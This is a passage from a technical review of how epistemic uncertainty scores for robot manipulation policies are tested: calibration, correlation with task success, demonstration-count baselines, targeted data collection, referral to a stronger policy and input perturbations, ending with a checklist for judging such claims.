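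Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, answers Jiménez and colleagues with a test that doesn't need the true function. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a demonstrator passes the bottle on the left. The test groups the situations in which an ensemble's members give the same set of probabilities, and compares the members' variance $V$ with their average squared distance from the observed frequency $r$ in that group. If the members' mean is $m$, this distance is

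$$V + (r-m)^2,$$

so the two agree exactly when $r = m$. Hoarau calls such a model epistemically calibrated and argues that its uncertainty can be trusted locally, even if shared errors prevent a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The formula also shows that the test barely constrains the variance. Ten identical copies of a network have a variance of zero, yet they pass if their shared probability is right on average. Errors within a group can also cancel. If the networks ignore a stack of plates beside the bottle, they may predict "left" with a probability of 50% whether the plates block the right or the left. Half of the demonstrators across both cases go left, so the networks pass. The test is useful for finding wrong averages, but it can't show that the epistemic term has the right size.

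In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on two made-up, overlapping Gaussian clusters, because a straight line is the right boundary there. On image data, it was the second worst of six Bayesian and ensemble methods. A robot policy that fails a test on made-up data has a problem worth fixing, but passing may only mean that the made-up function suited the network.

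### Many demonstrations of one scene

Repeated human labels are a compromise between synthetic functions and ordinary logs. Hofman and colleagues use datasets in which several people label the same input, so the distribution of their labels approximates the true one. They treat how people label as part of the process that generates the data, much as a demonstrator's habits are part of what a policy learns.

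A robotics group could do the same by returning the cup and the arm to the same positions and asking 30 people to demonstrate the reach. If the reaches are roughly Gaussian, their variance estimates the true noise with a standard error of about 26%, which is precise enough to reveal an aleatoric term several times too high. The squared distance between the average reach and the policy's mean action, minus 1/30 of the reaches' variance, estimates the regret. Thirty demonstrations of one scene take a lot of work, so a group would probably do this for only a few scenes, including one where it suspects the policy has memorised the wrong target.

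## Testing the epistemic term on robots

Most robotics groups cannot collect thirty demonstrations of every scene that matters, so they usually test an epistemic score indirectly, by checking what it predicts. If the score measures the policy's ignorance, then where the score is high, the policy should fail more often, new demonstrations should help most, and a better-trained policy should have its largest advantage. Only the prediction about demonstrations follows directly from the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Failures can also come from noise, and a better-trained policy may do better because the task is hard.

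The published tests mostly use quantities related to the epistemic term, such as velocity-field disagreement, instead of the variance of the mean action in cm². These tests can show whether a score ranks situations usefully, but not whether its size is right.

### Correlation with task success

Römer and colleagues used LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated household tasks with several steps each. They computed velocity-field disagreement between two fine-tuned policies for the first observation of an attempt, averaged it over many starting positions, and compared the tasks' averages with their success rates. They repeated this as the policies learned from more demonstrations. In the table, 1 means that success always falls as the score rises, and 0 means no relation:

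| Policy | Velocity-field disagreement | Log variance across policies | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA (550 million weights) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA (900 million) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| FastWAM (6 billion, also predicts future images) | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.29 |

The log variance is the closest of the three to the epistemic term because it is computed from the variance of the two policies' actions when both start from the same noise.

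With ten tasks, a single rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Averaging over 15 rounds of fine-tuning and three training runs makes the correlations less noisy, but they still come from the same ten tasks. The correlation of 0.44 for the largest policy is weak evidence by itself, although velocity-field disagreement did best on all three policies.

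Römer and colleagues also changed only the wording of the instructions, using five versions progressively further from the original. As success fell, velocity-field disagreement rose more steadily than the other scores they compared. They warn that a score from the first image may miss some difficulties, because a simple-looking scene can involve complicated contact between objects.

### A count of demonstrations does as well

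Keller and colleagues repeated the test with SmolVLA and added a score that needs no neural network. The score is $1/(1+n)$ for a task with $n$ demonstrations in the training data, so it is 1 for a task with no demonstrations and 0.2 for a task with four.

For each of three random seeds, they trained a policy on demonstrations that covered three of the ten tasks. They tested it before and after ten rounds of randomly chosen extra demonstrations, with three attempts from each of 500 starting conditions (50 per task). The table gives the correlation with success, averaged over both tests. It also gives the within-task AUROC after the ten rounds, which compares failures only with successes at the same task.

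| Score | Correlation with success | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, vision-language backbone | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Kernel variance, action expert | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Velocity-field disagreement, two policies | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Log variance, two policies | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The kernel scores, which need only one policy, match the ensemble. But the count correlates with success at least as well as any of them. (The correlations have standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.19 across the three seeds, so the exact order of the top rows means little.)

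Before the extra demonstrations, the policies failed almost every attempt at the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at the other three, so any score that can distinguish the two groups correlates highly with success. Across the nine scores that Keller and colleagues compared, a score's correlation with the count almost completely determined its correlation with success. The correlation between these two values was above 0.99 before the extra demonstrations and 0.94 after them.

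*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in failure prediction for software agents, using two programming tasks. An agent attempts each task ten times and fails once at one and nine times at the other. Scoring each attempt by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 attempts but exactly 0.5 within either task. Such a score can help decide which task should get more computing time, but not which attempt to stop.

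Recognising which tasks the demonstrations cover is still useful. In a new kitchen, nobody can look up how many training demonstrations show a similar scene, but a kernel score estimates a similar quantity without task labels. However, a high correlation across tasks is little evidence that the score can distinguish a cup in the far corner of the table from one in the middle within the same task.

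### How much of the outcome a score could predict

An attempt's outcome depends on the task, on the starting condition and on chance during the run. If we count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the law of total variance splits the variance of the outcomes into these three parts. Suppose there are two tasks with two starting positions each:

| Task | Success rate, first position | Success rate, second position | Average |
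|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Close the drawer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overall success rate is 0.55, so the total variance is $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. Each task's average differs from the overall rate by 0.25, which gives a variance between tasks of 0.0625, or 25% of the total. The success rate at each position differs from its task's average by 0.1 for the cup and 0.2 for the drawer, which adds $(0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025$, or 10%. The remaining 65% is variation between repeated attempts from the same position.

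No score computed before the robot moves can predict that remaining part. Even a score based on the exact values of all four success rates would reach an AUROC of only 0.66 within the cup task.

Keller and colleagues measured the same three shares for SmolVLA, with a correction for having only three attempts per condition:

| Source of variance | Before the extra demonstrations | After ten rounds |
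|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Between starting conditions of a task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Between attempts from one condition | about 20% | about 44% |

At first, there was almost no variation within a task for a score to detect. After ten rounds there was more, but the variation between repeated attempts was about twice as large, so even an excellent score might have had a low within-task AUROC. The best score reached 0.61 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.66), and the ensemble reached 0.55 (0.51 to 0.60).

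Another reason for doubt doesn't depend on the noisy outcomes. Within a task, the kernel score on the backbone and velocity-field disagreement gave rankings of the starting conditions with a rank correlation of only 0.25 to 0.27, so the two rankings can't both be close to the correct order.

### Collecting demonstrations where the score is high

Römer and colleagues built a collection procedure called SAVE around velocity-field disagreement. Each round works as follows:

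1. Score the first observation of every candidate starting position and average the scores for each task.
2. Draw a task at random, with a probability proportional to its average score raised to the power $\tau$.
3. Request a demonstration from the most uncertain starting position in that task.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the round's budget is used up, then fine-tune on a mixture of old and new demonstrations.

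For two tasks with average scores of 1 and 2, $\tau = 2.5$ gives the more uncertain task 85% of the requests. Drawing tasks at random prevents all the requests from going to one task before the scores can be updated with the new data.

With SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, this procedure reached a success rate of 66.1% over the last three rounds, compared with 61.0% when it used the log variance and 52.6% with random requests. Most of the gain came from choosing tasks by their scores. Drawing tasks uniformly instead lowered success by 11.1 percentage points, while choosing starting positions at random lowered it by 3.4.

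Push-T is a better test of how well the score picks starting positions, because it has only one task. Velocity-field disagreement reached 59.3% there, compared with 54.3% for the log variance and 46.3% for random requests. It beat the log variance in nine of ten training runs.

On a real arm with three tasks, the policy reached 47% after 150 demonstrations, compared with 39% for the best alternative, random choice. The log variance did worse than random choice, although it had done better in every simulation. Each evaluation used 30 attempts and gave partial credit for completed steps. If the attempts had counted only as successes or failures, the difference between two evaluations would have a standard error of about 13 points, so the 8-point lead could easily be chance. The lead is more credible because it also appeared at earlier evaluations, where the other methods needed at least 30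 more demonstrations to catch up, if they did at all.

Some of the advantage over random requests in simulation arises because the procedure allows requests for demonstrations that the policy already has. When Keller and colleagues repeated the LIBERO-10 experiment, 75 random requests produced only 46 new demonstrations on average, partly because three of the ten tasks were already in the training data. Velocity-field disagreement produced 69, and the kernel scores produced 75. The final success rates were 54.7% for random requests, 61.9% for velocity-field disagreement and 65.7% for the kernel score on the backbone. A random method that never requested the same demonstration twice would be a fairer comparison.

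In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) used a stricter control. They ran π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs action tokens, until a learned predictor indicated that the policy needed help, then recorded a demonstration from that moment to the end of the task. As the control, they recorded the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the usual starting positions. The policy succeeded in 72.4% of 500 attempts after fine-tuning on the targeted demonstrations, 60.2% after fine-tuning on the ordinary ones, and 59.8% before fine-tuning.

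This rules out the mix of tasks and the amount of data as explanations, but not the states in which the demonstrations began. The targeted demonstrations started mid-task, in states the policy had reached through its own errors. Demonstrations from such states can help even without selection by uncertainty, which is the idea behind DAgger. A comparison with demonstrations started at random moments in the same runs would show whether that selection matters. Even a favourable result wouldn't validate an epistemic term, because the help predictor learned from labelled examples and used several features of the token probabilities, including aleatoric ones.

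How the policy learns from new demonstrations also affects the result. When Karli and Fitzgerald fine-tuned on the targeted demonstrations alone, success dropped to 28.4% because the policy forgot tasks it had already learned. Someone who saw only that number might wrongly conclude that the demonstrations chosen using the score were useless.

### Referral to a stronger policy

In a referral test, the robot keeps the situations with low scores and hands the others to a supervisor, usually a policy trained on more data. Let $p_i$ be the robot's success rate from condition $i$ and $s_i$ the supervisor's. If the robot refers the share $q$ of conditions with the highest scores, a set called $R_q$, their combined success rate is

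$$A(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_i + \mathbf{1}\{i \in R_q\}\,(s_i - p_i)\Big].$$

Each referral changes the total by $s_i - p_i$, which is negative if the supervisor does worse. Keller and colleagues compare this curve with random referral and with the best possible order, which they can work out once they have measured all the success rates:

$$\text{normalised area} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big[A(q) - A_\text{random}(q)\big]\,dq}{\int_0^1 \big[A_\text{best}(q) - A_\text{random}(q)\big]\,dq}.$$

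Random referral scores 0 and the best order scores 1.

Suppose there are four situations. The demonstrations don't cover the far corner, and the frosted screen hides the cup from both policies:

| Situation | Robot | Supervisor | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far corner | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| Behind the frosted screen | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Middle of the table, left side | 90% | 90% | 0 |
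| Middle of the table, right side | 90% | 90% | 0 |

One score detects missing knowledge and ranks the corner first. Another detects noise and ranks the screen first. Both treat the remaining three situations as tied, and the robot may give up one situation:

| Measure | Score for missing knowledge | Score for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the three situations the robot keeps | 73% | 67% |
| Combined success with the supervisor | 78% | 60% |
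| Normalised area | 1 | −0.33 |

Without abstaining, the robot succeeds 60% of the time. An ordinary abstention test measures success only in the situations the robot keeps, so both scores appear to help. In the referral test, referring the screen situation doesn't improve the noise score's result, because the supervisor can't see through the screen either. The noise score's area is negative because ranking by noise refers the screen situation first and delays the referral that would have helped.

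The measure still gives some credit for detecting ambiguity. If the supervisor moved more steadily and succeeded 60% of the time behind the screen, a score that detected only noise would get some credit for referring that situation.

In the LIBERO-10 experiment, the supervisor had the same architecture as SmolVLA but had learned from demonstrations of all the tasks, and it succeeded in about 80% of attempts. Over all 500 conditions, the normalised area was 0.50 and 0.51 for the two kernel scores, 0.48 for velocity-field disagreement, and 0.52 for the count of demonstrations. Within tasks, after the ten rounds, the best score had an area of only 0.11 and was the only one whose 95% interval excluded zero.

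Keller and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to chance by ranking the starting conditions by the supervisor's gain in one attempt and testing that ranking on the other two. The ranking scored only 0.27, so how both policies did from a starting condition in one attempt was a poor guide to how they would do in another.

Referral can also work well with scores that are not epistemic. In *VLA Handover*, Nishio (2026) had a robot run SmolVLA and switch mid-attempt to the larger π0.5 on a server when FIPER's alarm, which combines novelty with action entropy, went off. On one set of simulated tasks, success rose from 83.8% to 94.4%, close to the 96.8% of π0.5 alone, with 77% fewer requests to the server. The gain depended on allowing 500 steps per attempt. With the benchmark's usual limit of 280, success was 82.4% with the switch and 82.0% without it. So higher success after referral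 shows that the whole system is useful, but it isn't evidence that its score measures ignorance.

### Changing one input at a time

Ordinary starting conditions differ too little within a task to test a score properly, so Keller and colleagues introduced differences of their own. They altered the instruction, the camera images, the scene or the robot's reported state, and measured how well each score distinguished altered first observations from normal ones of the same task. The table gives the AUROC for some of the changes, including that of the best kernel score that reads only one input:

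| Change | Best single-input score | Kernel variance, action expert | Velocity-field disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One typing error in the instruction | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Workspace camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Wrist camera black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Reported gripper position off by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
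| Instruction names objects missing from the scene | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Each single-input score here is computed from one input before the network combines it with the others. The score for the robot's state detected the wrong gripper position every time, while the scores for the whole policy mostly missed it. With the wrong instruction, every single-input score stayed at chance because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. Only scores computed from the combined representation detected the mismatch.

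Changes that a score detected better generally lowered success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 across all changes. But mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score with no measured loss of success, and some scene changes that the scores detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points.

Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless because the policy doesn't need them, such as a strange instruction when the policy can recognise the task from the scene. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for two related VLAs on the same simulated tasks. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 38 points, and OpenVLA-OFT's by 1 point, which is within the noise. They then gave each policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene, to measure how much its success depended on the instruction. Across three policies and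 four sets of tasks, rewording reduced success only where the policy relied heavily on the instruction.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, after which rewording no longer reduced its success. A control policy given the same extra training with the original wording still lost 32 points from rewording. This is good evidence that missing data caused the failures. The same experiment could test an uncertainty score by checking whether the score falls for the first policy and stays high for the control.

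A smaller disagreement can also predict failure better than a larger one. For OpenVLA-OFT, small crops and colour changes in the images moved the predicted actions four times as much as rewording the instruction did. But at the first few predictions of an attempt, only the disagreement between actions predicted from different rewordings helped predict failure, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Keller and colleagues used the altered inputs to build a better referral test within tasks. They trained a new supervisor on such changes, so it succeeded in 71% of altered attempts, compared with 58% for the robot's own policy. On unaltered attempts, both succeeded 79% of the time. The normalised area within tasks rose to 0.46 for the kernel score on the action expert and 0.40 for velocity-field disagreement. The scores can therefore rank situations within a task if the differences are large enough. The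 test was favourable, though, because the supervisor was trained on the kinds of changes it faced. When the camera was moved, both policies did similarly badly, so referring those situations gained almost nothing, however well the scores detected them.

### A checklist for claims about epistemic uncertainty

A reader can judge most claims to have measured a policy's epistemic uncertainty with the following questions:

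1. What differs between the predictions that the score compares? If only the action-generation noise or the mixture component changes, the spread is aleatoric, whatever the paper calls it.
2. Does the score fall after demonstrations of the same situation, and stay high after equally many demonstrations of something unrelated? For a kernel score the fall is automatic, so check whether the policy's actions improve as well.
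3. Does it do better than a count of demonstrations per task? If the paper doesn't report the count, a high correlation with success may mean only that the score recognises which tasks are in the training data.
4. Can it distinguish failures from successes at the same task? This needs several attempts from each starting condition, because otherwise a poor score and a noisy outcome look the same.
5. Did failed and successful attempts have equally many chances to produce a high score? In one of Li and colleagues' tests, successes took a median of 13 predictions and failures 28, so length alone had an AUROC of 1.00. Four disagreement scores had AUROCs of 0.84 to 1.00 over whole attempts, but only 0.44 to 0.63 over the first five predictions. (Only 14 of the 500 attempts failed, so the lower values are imprecise.)
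6. In a data-collection experiment, did the comparison method receive as many new demonstrations, of the same tasks and from similar moments? Otherwise the gain may come from one of these differences.
7. In a referral experiment, did the authors measure the helper's actual success? Assuming that the helper always succeeds gives a score credit for noise that the helper can't overcome. Also check whether a score from a single policy's samples does equally well.
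8. Did the tests include harmless changes, such as a new object in the background? A novelty detector can do very well if every unfamiliar scene in the test also makes the policy fail.
9. Does the paper use the size of the score or only the order? A threshold in cm² or an epistemic share of the variance requires a test with known noise.
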